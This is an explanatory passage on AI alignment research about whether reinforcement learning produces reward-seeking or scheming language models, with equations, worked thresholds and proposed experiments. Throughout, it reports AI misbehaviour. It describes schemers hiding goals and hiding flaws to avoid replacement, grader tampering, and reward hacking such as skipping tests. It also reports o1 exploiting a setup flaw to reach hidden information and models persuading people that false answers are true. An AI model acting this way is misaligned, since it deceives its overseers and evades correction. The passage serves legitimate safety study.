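Carlsmith discusses a third possibility, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace. Once a schemer is seeking reward, the content of its long-term goal no longer affects its score. Training might therefore change the schemer's secret goal from paperclips to staples, which could be easier than removing the scheming. So even if the original goal fades, the model might still be a schemer.

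In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), members of Højmark's team think current reward-seeking is probably terminal, though they say their measurements also fit instrumental reward-seeking. They suggest testing for the instrumental kind by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. If a model wants approval only to protect a long-term goal, it should care less about a grader that can't affect that goal.

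### What a reward-seeker does when there is no reward

Most of a model's work in deployment gets no reward. A task-seeking model can carry on as before, since a user who asks for a median function still wants a correct one, but it is unclear what a model that values reward would then be aiming for.

A model that values reward still has its usual reason to do well in real conversations if developers keep training on a random sample of them, because any conversation might be used. There may also be a grader in Højmark and colleagues' broad sense, such as a monitor that checks for misconduct. They argue that without a grader, the approval the model was pursuing is undefined and no longer ties its behaviour to what the developers intend.

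Ngo objects that reward is a strange goal to carry over into deployment. A model that literally wanted reward would prioritize persuading people to add each conversation to the training data. Whether it wanted this would also depend on an arbitrary choice of reward values. Under DeepSeek's method, rewards of −1 for failure and 0 for success produce the same updates as rewards of 0 and 1. But if the model counts an unused conversation as zero, it would have a reason to get the conversation into the training data only if rewards were 0 and 1.

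Carlsmith cites an exchange on this point between Ngo and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that training would discourage such behaviour. If a model gives up some reward to get an episode into the training data, the algorithm weakens that tendency because it led to lower reward. The model is left with a habit of acting to get the highest reward on the assumption that the episode will be used in training. Ngo replied with the case of a model that learns, from a credible source, that developers will use its data only if it misbehaves badly. If the model assumes its data will be used, it seems to have a reason to misbehave just enough to meet that condition. Christiano responded that those episodes would get low reward, so training would correct this too. This is a good account of what training favours if it includes such cases, but it doesn't settle what a model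 would do when it first met one in deployment.

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways a fitness-seeking model might handle evidence that it is no longer in training. Suppose a model is 99% sure that its current task is real work that nobody will grade. It might act entirely on the remaining 1% and do whatever would score well in training. Or it might give reward about 1% of its usual weight and let its other motives decide. Training somewhat favors the first approach, because a model that mistakes training for deployment and makes less effort will lose reward. This advantage may be slight if nothing in training looks as real as deployment does.

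If the other motives take over, the result depends on what they are. A model that cares somewhat about doing good work might become more helpful once it stopped thinking about scores, while one with a slight desire for power might become more dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a less predictable possibility, in which a capable model finds strong evidence that no reward exists, reflects on what it really wants, and settles on a new goal.

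Carlsmith also distinguishes between the graders a model might aim to satisfy. A model trained in 2023 might keep trying to satisfy the 2023 graders, or it might try to satisfy whatever graders are in use later. Carlsmith thinks the second is more likely if training continues, because a model that keeps following outdated standards will lose reward. A model might also care about the output of an actual grading system or about what some imagined evaluators would think. If it cares about the actual system's output, it has a clear reason to tamper with that system, but if the evaluators are imagined, there may be nothing to tamper with.

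*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a model that has learned to behave well only because "the grader wants alignment", and that might stop doing so where it sees no clear grader. The model might also learn that graders check for different things in different kinds of settings. Good behaviour learned in one setting would then have little effect in another, even if the same desire to please graders drove the model in both.

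Return on the action, like reward on the episode, is undefined when nobody assigns a reward. Influence in deployment is still a meaningful aim in that case. A model with this aim would try to stay in use, which for a time could mean working well and hiding anything that might get it replaced. A schemer has a goal outside training from the start and would wait for a good opportunity to pursue it.

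Redwood Research expects that developers could redirect a reward-seeking model with a little extra training, or perhaps just a trustworthy description of how a task will be graded, because the model would mainly need to update its beliefs about what earns reward. This would also make the model easier for others to manipulate. Someone trying to take control of it could promise it a later reward, and it might cooperate if it believed the promise.

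## A mathematical model of how diversity changes selection

If seeking reward helps a model do well in every environment, training in each one can strengthen reward-seeking. But each environment also strengthens the ordinary skills that work there, and a model that is already good at a task has little to gain by thinking about its grader. Whether reward-seeking grows depends on how often the model thinks about reward at the start, how much this helps, and how quickly the model learns to do well without it.

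The 2026 post *Physics of RL* models this race mathematically, starting from Redwood Research's behavioral selection model. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

### The quantities in the model

The author sorts attempts into two types. In one, the model reasons about reward or its grader and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it doesn't. Three numbers then describe the model in environment i:

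- p_i is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking.
- S_i, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward on reward-seeking attempts.
- L_i, the local skill, is the average reward on all other attempts. The author calls it local because habits that work in one environment may not help in another.

The difference S_i − L_i is the skill gap. The model's average reward in the environment is

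$$R_i = p_i S_i + (1-p_i)L_i .$$

Suppose that in the code environment 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.3. The average reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303.

Training changes all three numbers. Since each lies between 0 and 1, it is convenient to track its log-odds, which for p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and can rise or fall without limit. The equations below follow from the author's assumptions by moving each log-odds in the direction that raises reward, though the notation and the placing of constants may differ from the post:

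$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(p_i) = a_p\sum_j C^p_{ij}\;p_j(1-p_j)(S_j-L_j)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(S_i) = a_S\sum_j C^S_{ij}\;p_j\,S_j(1-S_j)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(L_i) = a_L\sum_j C^L_{ij}\;(1-p_j)\,L_j(1-L_j)$$

Here logit means log-odds and t is training time. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common if it currently earns more than the alternative (S_j > L_j) and less common if it earns less. The factors p_j and 1 − p_j in the other two equations mean that a skill improves only on the attempts that use it.

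The constants a_p, a_S and a_L are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity changes for a given amount of practice. The C terms measure transfer between environments. For example, C^p_ij is how much a push towards reward-seeking in environment j also makes the model more reward-seeking in environment i. An environment's effect on itself is 1, and its effect on others is presumably smaller. The author expects more transfer between environments that are more alike.

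In a reply to a comment, the author explains that p covers reasoning about any part of the reward process, from what the grader wants to a number stored in memory. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether an AI values reward for its own sake.

### One environment

In the code example, reward-seeking attempts earn twice as much as the others but make up only 1% of attempts. If all three learnabilities are 1 and there is no other environment, the log-odds of reward-seeking start rising at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. The log-odds of the local skill rise at 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.208, which is 70 times as fast. Local skill will probably catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common.

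The reward-seeking skill gets so little practice that it barely improves. After a while, ordinary attempts may earn more reward, and training then starts to push reward-seeking back down.

When training runs until nothing changes, the final value of p depends on the learnabilities. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment either because it starts with a positive skill gap that the local skill improves too slowly to close, or because it has no advantage at first but learns so quickly that it soon gets ahead.

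A commenter on the post suggests why a reward-seeking model might learn quickly. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may be more likely to try strategies that work, even if it is bad at this at first, and may carry what it learns from one task to the next. The commenter concedes that the opposite is quite plausible, because a task-specific drive may make the best strategy for that task easier to notice.

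### Many identical environments

Now suppose there are N environments with the same starting values, and that a push in any one of them carries over to each of the others by the same fraction. If that fraction is τ_p for the tendency to seek reward, the N equations for p collapse into one, with an effective learnability of

$$a_p\,[\,1+(N-1)\,\tau_p\,].$$

The two skills have expressions of the same form, with their own fractions, τ_S and τ_L. The mathematics is otherwise the same as for one environment, so adding environments only changes the learnabilities.

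With 101 environments, τ_p = 0.5 and τ_L = 0.01, the tendency to seek reward changes 51 times as fast as it would in one environment, while local skill improves twice as fast. If τ_p = τ_L, both speed up by the same factor, so the added environments give reward-seeking no advantage over local skill.

In this model, more environments can help reward-seeking in two situations. If the reward-seeking skill transfers better than the tendency to use it, and local skill transfers worse, every added environment improves reward-seeking's chances. In most such cases, enough environments will make reward-seeking win, even if it would lose with only one. If the skill and the tendency transfer about equally well, more environments help only if reward-seeking already has a positive skill gap or its skill is very easy to learn.

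The main result comes from a case where the initial skill gap is positive, reward-seeking transfers well, and local skill hardly transfers. The author varied p_0, the probability of reward-seeking before training, and recorded the critical diversity, which is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. The critical diversity rose as p_0 fell, and the points lie on a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

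The equations suggest why. Write P for p/p_0, the factor by which reward-seeking has grown. While p is small and N is large, the first equation becomes roughly

$$\frac{dP}{dt} \approx a_p\,\tau_p\,(N p_0)\,P^2\,(S-L).$$

N and p_0 appear only as their product, both here and in the equation for the reward-seeking skill. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, training on ten times as many environments follows exactly the same course. On logarithmic axes, the combinations of N and p_0 that produce the same course lie on a straight line with a slope of −1.

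*We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, sketches a similar law. It assumes that gaming the oversight is harder to learn than doing the task, but that a model that learns to game one environment can use the skill in others. Under these assumptions, with enough environments, even a small initial tendency to game the oversight grows until it dominates, and the change could be abrupt. In a separate example about model size, gaming would help larger models in more environments if they understand their graders better.

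### Environments that differ

Another simulation used unequal environments, since real ones are not identical. Each environment had a random position in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments decreased with the distance between them. Transfer had a separate range for each of the two skills and for the tendency to seek reward. Each environment also had its own randomly drawn learnabilities, starting skills and starting probabilities.

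The simulations used between 1 and 10,000 environments. Critical diversity was the smallest number of environments at which the average probability of reward-seeking passed a threshold. The simulations were repeated over many random draws for three distributions of environments: a bell-shaped one in 4 dimensions, a bell-shaped one in 100 dimensions, and a 4-dimensional one with more outliers.

Critical diversity rose as the starting probability fell, in much the same pattern as before. The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The author adjusted the spacing in each arrangement to put critical diversity in a convenient range, so the simulated numbers of environments have little meaning and only the slopes are informative.

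The slopes were similar in all three arrangements, which the author found surprising and left as an open question. The product N × p_0 may partly explain this. If environments fill a fixed region, doubling their number roughly doubles how many lie close enough to affect any given one, whatever the region's shape. In every arrangement, this would offset halving the starting probability, as long as ordinary skill transfers little.

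### A worked threshold

A simpler calculation gives a definite threshold. It is an illustration made for this reference, uses invented numbers, and leaves out most of the post's detail.

Suppose N environments all push on one shared tendency to seek reward, each at rate c. Reward-seeking attempts start with an advantage g in average reward, and the advantage shrinks exponentially at rate λ as ordinary skill improves. For small p,

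$$\frac{dp}{dt} = N c\, g\, e^{-\lambda t}\, p^2 .$$

The p² arises because a rare kind of attempt seldom comes up, so it contributes little to each update, and because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability only slightly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only how often the model uses each one. In its equations for two policies, a rare policy also grows at a rate proportional to p².

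Dividing both sides by p² and adding up the changes from the start of training to time t gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{N c g}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right).$$

The right-hand side can never exceed Ncg/λ. If that limit is smaller than 1/p_0, then p levels off at a small value. If it is larger, p grows without bound in this approximation, which in reality means that it leaves the range where the approximation holds and reward-seeking takes over. The condition for this is

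$$N > N^* = \frac{\lambda}{c\,g\,p_0}.$$

With λ/c = 0.01 and g = 0.2, the threshold is 50 environments if reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 1,000, and 500 if it starts at one in 10,000. These thresholds barely change if we include the factors that matter when p is no longer small, since reward-seeking then reaches half of all attempts at about 50.6 and 500.9 environments.

The change around the threshold is sharp. Below it, p ends at p_0/(1 − N/N*). If p starts at 0.001, 25 environments only double it to 0.002, and 45 raise it to 0.01. But with 100 environments, reward-seeking rises rapidly while it still has half its original advantage. So a developer who added environments gradually might see almost no reward-seeking until shortly before it became common.

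The specific thresholds are not meaningful, since they would be 5,000 and 50,000 if λ/c were 1 instead of 0.01. The straight-line relationship is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the p² term. In the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection that the post's equations resemble, a rare type grows in proportion to p. If training worked like that, making reward-seeking ten times rarer would raise the threshold by only about a third.

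Smooth equations describe very rare behaviour poorly. At p_0 = 0.001, about four of the 4,096 attempts in one of NVIDIA's updates would be reward-seeking, and at p_0 = 0.0001, about two updates in three would include no reward-seeking attempts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which simulates training on a single task, found that runs with the same starting point could end up behaving differently depending on their first few samples. Outcomes varied more with small batches and large updates. A realistic threshold would therefore be a range in which some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't.

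The calculation assumes that training continues until ordinary skill can improve no further. If a developer splits a fixed number of attempts equally among N environments, ordinary skill improves more slowly in each one, but the combined push towards reward-seeking is no stronger than in a single environment. Over a total training time T, takeover requires, at a minimum, that cgT > 1/p_0, however many environments there are. With c = 1, g = 0.2 and p_0 = 0.001, T has to be more than 5,000, while in a single environment 100 units of time are enough to remove 63% of the advantage.

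### When ordinary skill transfers too

So far λ has not depended on N, which means that learning to write code does nothing for mathematics. Suppose instead that practice in each environment improves ordinary skill in every other at a fraction τ of the rate at which it improves it at home. The advantage of reward-seeking then shrinks at the rate λ[1 + (N − 1)τ], and the threshold becomes

$$N > \frac{N^*(1-\tau)}{1-N^*\tau},$$

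where N* is the threshold without transfer. Once τ reaches 1/N*, no number of environments is enough.

| Starting probability | No transfer | τ = 0.1% | τ = 1% | τ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 53 | 99 | No threshold |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 999 | No threshold | No threshold |

In this illustration, if reward-seeking starts at one in 1,000, a 2% transfer between ordinary skills is enough to prevent it from taking over. The rarer reward-seeking is, the less transfer this takes. With complete transfer, N cancels out of the comparison and diversity makes no difference. The illustration is less favorable to reward-seeking than the post's own model, where the reward-seeking skill can also improve and transfer, and this could preserve its advantage for longer.

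Apollo Research hypothesises that if such a scaling law holds and its mechanism is robust, implementation details can change when the problem appears but not whether it does. The table gives reason for caution about this, because a small change in how well ordinary skill transfers can determine whether there is any threshold.

Ordinary skill does transfer in real language models, but unevenly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every other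 task.

These results can't be used to calculate τ, which would require comparing rates of learning. But they make it hard to assume that ordinary skill stays within its own environment. They also conflict with the assumption that transfer between all environments is equal and positive, since training on one task can make a model worse at another. The post's simulations with unequal environments let transfer vary, but only with how close two environments are, so they don't appear to include negative transfer.

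Cheng and colleagues also provide some theoretical support for the post's assumption that transfer from different tasks adds up. In their model, an AI first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. They prove that training shifts the log-odds between two strategies on a new task by the sum of the shifts on the training tasks, each weighted by that task's similarity to the new one. If a new task has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 20 training tasks, and training shifts the log-odds by 1 on each of these, the shift on the new task is 2. However, they assume that the training tasks don't overlap, so their proof covers transfer to new tasks but not the mutual reinforcement between training environments that produces a critical diversity.

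### Costs, borrowed skill and arithmetic

The author lists several assumptions as unrealistic, including that attempts divide into just two types and that ordinary skill and reward-seeking skill don't affect each other. One comment on the post focuses on the second of these. A model that works out what the unit tests check still has to write the function, so reward-seeking may depend on local skill in every environment. The commenter argues that training then shouldn't favour reward-seeking, because continuing to improve the local skill would be easier than developing reward-seeking as well.

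The author had considered a version in which reward-seeking attempts improve as local skill does, but not the other way round, and reached the opposite conclusion, that it would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The two views differ over the penalty for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking involves. Suppose knowledge of the grader adds b to the reward that a given level of skill would earn, and the extra reasoning subtracts k. If b is greater than k, improving the local skill never removes the difference in reward, because it helps both kinds of attempt equally. Reward-seeking then eventually takes over even in one environment, and more environments only speed it up. If k is greater than b, reward-seeking never takes over, however many environments there are. There is no critical diversity in either case.

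Whether the advantage b can last depends on the graders. The post's model gives both skills the same ceiling, as perfect graders would, so any advantage is temporary. If 1% of tasks have an exploitable fault, as in the earlier example, b stays at about 0.01 even after ordinary skill is perfect. With c = 1, p_0 = 0.001 and no cost, takeover would then need about 100,000 units of training time in one environment and 2,000 in fifty. A cost k above 0.01 would prevent it. The post's model leaves out length penalties, but those that DeepSeek uses would make k larger than zero.

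A model's limited capacity could also favour reward-seeking. The same commenter points out that skills take up some of this capacity. If one general skill could replace hundreds of local ones, training might settle on it however rare it was at first. The post's equations have no term for this.

A more basic objection is that something can transfer well without being reward-seeking. The commenter's example is arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. Only the labels in the equations refer to reward. p could equally be the probability that the model checks its arithmetic or rereads the instructions, and the author notes that the analysis could apply to other patterns of thought, such as seeking power.

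Common habits like these would have a large head start over reward-seeking. If a model rereads the instructions in 5% of its attempts, and this gives the same advantage of 0.2, the threshold in the worked example is one environment. The habit would become standard almost at once and raise the reward of ordinary attempts, so reward-seeking would have less to add.

The theorem from Cheng and colleagues gives a related prediction for training with a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. After long training, the model keeps only the strategies that worked on the largest similarity-weighted share of training tasks, in their original proportions relative to one another. Suppose a model starts with narrow strategies 90% of the time, follows the instructions 9.9% of the time and seeks reward 0.1% of the time, and the last two strategies work on every training task. Diverse training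 would eliminate the narrow strategies and leave 99% instruction-following and 1% reward-seeking, so reward-seeking would become ten times as common without becoming dominant.

### What researchers have measured and what they could test

No one has yet measured the post's main quantities for reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues come closest to measuring p, since they recorded how often models reason openly about graders and how strongly beliefs about a grader change behaviour, but their method doesn't separate the skill gap from learnability or transfer.

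Other work has measured parts of the mechanism with harmless stand-ins. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, after which the model almost always answered as Alice. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B.

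In this case, the tendency that training strengthened in one environment clearly carried over almost completely to another, as the post assumes reward-seeking does. But the researchers built the two characters to span both environments, and each character already had its skills. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a tendency to think about graders would carry over from code to conversation in the same way.

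The author of *Physics of RL* thinks it would be hopeless to check the assumptions one by one in existing training runs, and proposes a controlled experiment on language models instead. It would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of environments in which reasoning about reward improves performance. If there is no such advantage, create one by fine-tuning the model or adjusting the environments.
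2. Use supervised fine-tuning to make this reasoning common enough for a small training run to pick up.
3. Train on each environment separately. Check whether reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve and grows faster where the skill gap is larger, and measure how far the reasoning and the ordinary skills transfer to the other environments.
4. Train on groups of environments and see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting level than it needs in one environment.

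The last step tests the central prediction. If the model is right, reward-seeking should need a lower starting level each time the number of environments increases, and plotting the two on logarithmic axes should give a nearly straight line. The third step may be more informative because it would test an assumption behind this prediction, that reward-seeking transfers better than ordinary skill.

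For ordinary skills, *Banyan* (2026) provides a procedurally generated environment for studying how task diversity affects transfer in agents that move to new tasks while still learning. Geodesic lists training on several tasks as an open extension of its toy model.

The proposed experiment does not compare reward-seeking with another general habit. Researchers could add this comparison by giving a second copy of the model a habit that is equally common and useful but unrelated to graders, such as rereading the instructions before answering. If both habits spread equally fast as environments are added, the experiment would confirm that diversity favours general strategies, but not that it favours reward-seeking in particular.

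## Other aims that pay off in every task

Besides habits like rereading the instructions, a model can have aims that raise its reward on every kind of task. The most obvious is to do what the prompt asks. A model might also try to please the user, to appear successful, or to gain resources and information. If training strengthens whatever works on every task, it should strengthen these aims too. The case for reward-seeking then depends on how much more reward it brings than they do.

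### Four aims besides reward

Each of these aims leads to useful behaviour in most or all of the four example environments.

| Aim | Code | Mathematics | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the prompt asks | Write the function it describes | Solve the problem | Answer the request | Play well by the rules |
| Please the user | Deliver code that works | Give an answer the user can rely on | Write a reply the user likes | Little effect, unless a user wants a high score |
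| Appear to succeed | Pass the tests | State the right answer | Sound thorough and confident | Reach a high score |
| Gain resources or information | Read files, run experiments | Check more cases | Find out what the user needs | Collect money, pieces or territory |

A model that does what the prompt asks loses reward only where the grader checks for something else, as with the faulty median test. This aim can also spread beyond the tasks used in training. Ngo and colleagues note that OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, an early model, to follow instructions in English, and that it then followed instructions in French too. They think it had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages, and that more advanced models might extend the same aim to longer dialogues or more ambitious tasks than any in their training. The example is good evidence that a model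 can learn a general aim from narrower training, but weaker evidence about which aim it learned, because a model that wanted to please its raters would also have followed the French instructions.

The earlier table of aims listed pleasing the user as helpful only in chat, because it meant being agreeable in conversation. Giving users what they want is a broader aim that also applies to code and mathematics. It conflicts with earning reward when the user and the grader disagree. A friendly explanation that ends in the wrong number may please a user, but the program that checks the answer gives it 0. Even in chat, someone who asks for blunt criticism may want a reply that a preference model scores poorly, because most people would choose a kinder one.

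How a model can earn reward by appearing to succeed depends on how strict the grader is. In the mathematics environment, a confident tone adds nothing, so the model can appear successful only by getting the right answer. In chat, sounding right may be enough. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which further training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that their false answers were correct. This aim conflicts with getting reward when the grader looks more closely than the model expects, or when it rewards a plain admission of failure. A model can also pursue this aim when nobody is assigning a reward, since it can try to look successful to any user.

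Resources and information help with many tasks, but they bring no reward until the model uses them. A model that only read files would never submit a function. The model therefore needs another aim as well, and seeking resources leads to different behavior from seeking reward once gathering more no longer helps. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers then supplied more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Language models gather resources too. OpenAI's o1 found a mistake in the setup of its programming environment, used it to get access to hidden information, and completed its task in a way nobody had intended.

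### Following the task and following the grader

"Do what this task asks" and "get what this grader rewards" are both single aims whose details the model has to work out for each new task. They are about equally abstract, both apply in all four environments, and pursuing either one earns reward on nearly every episode. So the heuristic that models tend to learn aims that correlate with reward gives little reason to expect one over the other.

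The main difference is how the model fills in the blank. The model reads the prompt, but the reward arrives after the attempt is over. In the median problem, the prompt contains the instruction to average the two middle values, but the ten tests may be hidden. A chat prompt contains the user's request and usually nothing about the preference model. In the game, the rules probably explain the scoring, so both aims lead to the same moves. In general, both a task-seeking model and a reward-seeking model have to understand the prompt, but the reward-seeking model also has to guess how the grader works.

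*Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking always does well in training, provided the model is intelligent enough, can infer how the reward works, and is not penalized for the extra reasoning.

However, some prompts are too vague for the task-seeking model to rely on. A request for "a good short story" leaves almost everything open, and a model that can predict what raters tend to like can fill the gaps in a way that scores well. A mathematics problem might not specify whether to write the answer as 1/2 or 0.5, even though a crude checking program accepts only one. Thinking about the grader helps in both cases, although neither grader rewards the wrong task. How often this happens depends on how carefully developers write prompts and checks.

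### How much reward-seeking gains

A short calculation gives the size of the advantage when prompts are clear. It compares a task-seeking model with an equally skilled reward-seeking one, using three quantities:

- e is the share of episodes in which the grader rewards something other than the task as asked.
- d is the share of those episodes that the reward-seeking model detects.
- a is the share of the other episodes in which it wrongly suspects such a mismatch and gives an answer that the grader rejects.

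Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1 and that each model succeeds at whatever it decides to do. The task-seeking model earns 1 on every sound episode and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1 − e. The reward-seeking model earns 1 on the sound episodes that it does not wrongly suspect and on the mismatches that it detects, so its average is (1 − e)(1 − a) + e·d. The difference between them is

$$\text{advantage} = e\,d-(1-e)\,a .$$

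If e = 2%, d = 50% and a = 0.5%, then 200 of 10,000 episodes have a mismatch, and the reward-seeking model detects 100 of them. It also wrongly suspects a mismatch in 49 of the other 9,800. This gives it a net advantage of 51 episodes, or about 0.5 percentage points.

The advantage becomes a disadvantage when a exceeds e·d/(1 − e), which is about 1.02% in this example. There are 49 sound episodes for every one with a mismatch, so the model keeps the advantage only if it is more than 49 times as likely to suspect a mismatch in an episode that has one as in a sound episode. The table shows how sensitive the result is.

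| Mismatches (e) | Detected (d) | False suspicions (a) | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.5% | +4.55 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | +0.51 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | About 0 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | −0.25 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.5% | −0.09 |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | −0.96 |

The formula leaves out any reward lost by thinking about the grader. If a length penalty lowers the reward by an average of 0.006, the advantage in the second row disappears. The advantage also shrinks if the models are less skilled. If both fail half the time at whatever they attempt, every gain and loss in the table is half as large.

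Nobody seems to have measured all three quantities in one training run, but there are some hints about false suspicion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked an OpenAI model from late in its reinforcement learning for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model ignored the request and answered 4. If a real grader had been checking for odd numbers, this answer would have lost the reward.

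*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, when it entered alignment training, reasoned at great length in nearly any interaction about what the environment was "really about", and could justify almost any interpretation this way. Such a model might often be wrong in its suspicions and also use a lot of tokens on thinking. But the habit had survived earlier training, so it probably hadn't reduced the model's reward much there.

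OpenAI's study of part of its o3 model's training offers a hint about e·d, the share of episodes in which a model gains from a mismatch. The model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during this period, but the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in the training environments stayed very low. If OpenAI caught most of the hacks, e·d was also very low, and exploiting mismatches doesn't explain much of the increase in this reasoning. Reasoning about the grader may have helped in some other way, such as by filling gaps in vague prompts. OpenAI also points out that this reasoning can go wrong, since a model may recognise that it is in an alignment test but incorrectly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

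### Small advantages over a long training run

Defenders of the argument can reply that an advantage of half a percentage point matters if training applies it consistently for long enough. Unlike an advantage in skill, it lasts as long as the mismatches do.

How quickly it adds up depends on how a rare tendency grows. Suppose reward-seeking starts at one attempt in 1,000 and has a constant advantage of 0.0051. Under the replicator equation, a rare type grows in proportion to its frequency, and reward-seeking would reach half of all attempts after about 1,350 units of training time. Under the equations in the previous section, it grows in proportion to the square of its frequency, so reaching half would take nearly 200,000 units in one environment, or about 4,000 in fifty environments that strengthen the same tendency. The reply is therefore much stronger if reward-seeking transfers well or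 is already fairly common.

Chance matters too. An update the size of NVIDIA's would include only about four reward-seeking attempts at the start. The two models' scores differ on about 1.5% of episodes, so only about 6% of updates would include a reward-seeking attempt that scored differently because of its aim. Meanwhile, other tendencies would be growing, and an early lead can decide the outcome in the "rich-get-richer" dynamics that Geodesic describes.

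The advantage can also grow during training if developers discard problems that the model always solves. Suppose this removes 95% of the sound problems and none of the 2% with a mismatch. Mismatches then make up 29% of the remaining problems, and with the same d and a, the advantage rises from half a point to about 14 points.

The rate of false suspicion may also fall. Each time a false suspicion loses reward, training weakens whatever led to it, so a reward-seeking model could learn which signs of a mismatch to trust. But a task-seeking model can also learn from mismatches. If tests for medians often require the lower middle value, it could learn to return that value without any general interest in graders, and would then get much of the same extra reward.

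### A mixture of narrow motives

A model with many such habits may not need a general aim. It can have a separate motive for each kind of task and still earn as much reward. Researchers sometimes call such a mixture of motives a kludge, meaning a clumsy solution made of parts that happen to work together. *Physics of RL* mentions an extreme case in which the model memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

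Some of the motives may involve cheating. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests.

Training on other tasks does not remove such a motive, and the update rule shows why. Let w be a weight that affects only the habit of skipping tests. In a conversation about cooking, changing w would not alter the probability of any word in the reply, so

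$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0 .$$

Training multiplies this quantity by the advantage of the attempt. Because the quantity is zero, the result is zero however good or bad the reply was. A thousand conversations about cooking would therefore neither strengthen nor weaken the habit.

In real networks, though, most weights affect behaviour on many kinds of task, so training on conversation could accidentally disturb the coding habit. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If it removed 0.001% each time, an unused weight would lose about 10% of its size over 10,000 updates. But when training mixes all the tasks, nearly every update includes some code, which can restore the habit as fast as it fades.

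How many motives a model needs depends more on the number of grading methods than on the number of tasks. The 120,000 software problems in MiMo's training all use unit tests, so one motive to make tests pass could cover most of them. NVIDIA's 21 environments would require more motives, but perhaps fewer than 21 if several compare an answer with a reference in the same way.

Mixtures of motives do worst on tasks that fall between settings. Suppose a user shares code in chat and asks whether it is any good. The motive to please people favours praise, while the motive to make tests pass favours pointing out a bug. The model needs some way to choose, and a general aim provides one. Adding tasks like this would put more pressure on a mixture than adding the same number of tasks that each clearly belong to one setting.

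Selection can produce a mixture of aims. Ngo and colleagues compare learned goals to the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it went along with having more descendants. Evolution gave people many such desires rather than a single aim of passing on their genes. The comparison is imperfect because our ancestors had no concept of genes to aim at, while a language model has read a great deal about reward.

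### One general aim or many narrow ones

The main argument against mixtures is that a single aim is simpler. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English", because the second adds a restriction. Redwood Research makes a similar argument about fitness-seeking and scheming, where one goal applies in every context. It suggests that training might favour such a goal because training strengthens general patterns in more situations and may have a built-in bias towards simple solutions.

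A general aim still needs some knowledge about each environment, though. Suppose that each of N narrow motives takes up m units of a network's capacity. A general aim takes up M units once, plus r units in each environment for working out what the aim requires there. The general aim uses less capacity when M + Nr < Nm, or

$$N>\frac{M}{m-r},$$

provided that r is smaller than m. To illustrate with invented numbers, let m be 100 and M be 1,000. If learning what each grader rewards takes 80 units, aiming at reward saves capacity only with more than 50 environments. If the prompt contains most of what the model needs, so that r is 20 for following the task, 13 environments are enough. A model that could work out most graders from general knowledge would have a lower r for reward-seeking too, and the difference would shrink.

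Saving this capacity may not matter. Carlsmith estimates that even a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a very large model's capacity. At that size, a thousand narrow motives would take up at most 0.1%. A slight preference for simplicity might still decide between two sets of aims that earn equal reward. But a narrow motive can save computation, because the model can act on it without first working out what a general aim requires. Where developers penalise long answers, saving computation also increases reward.

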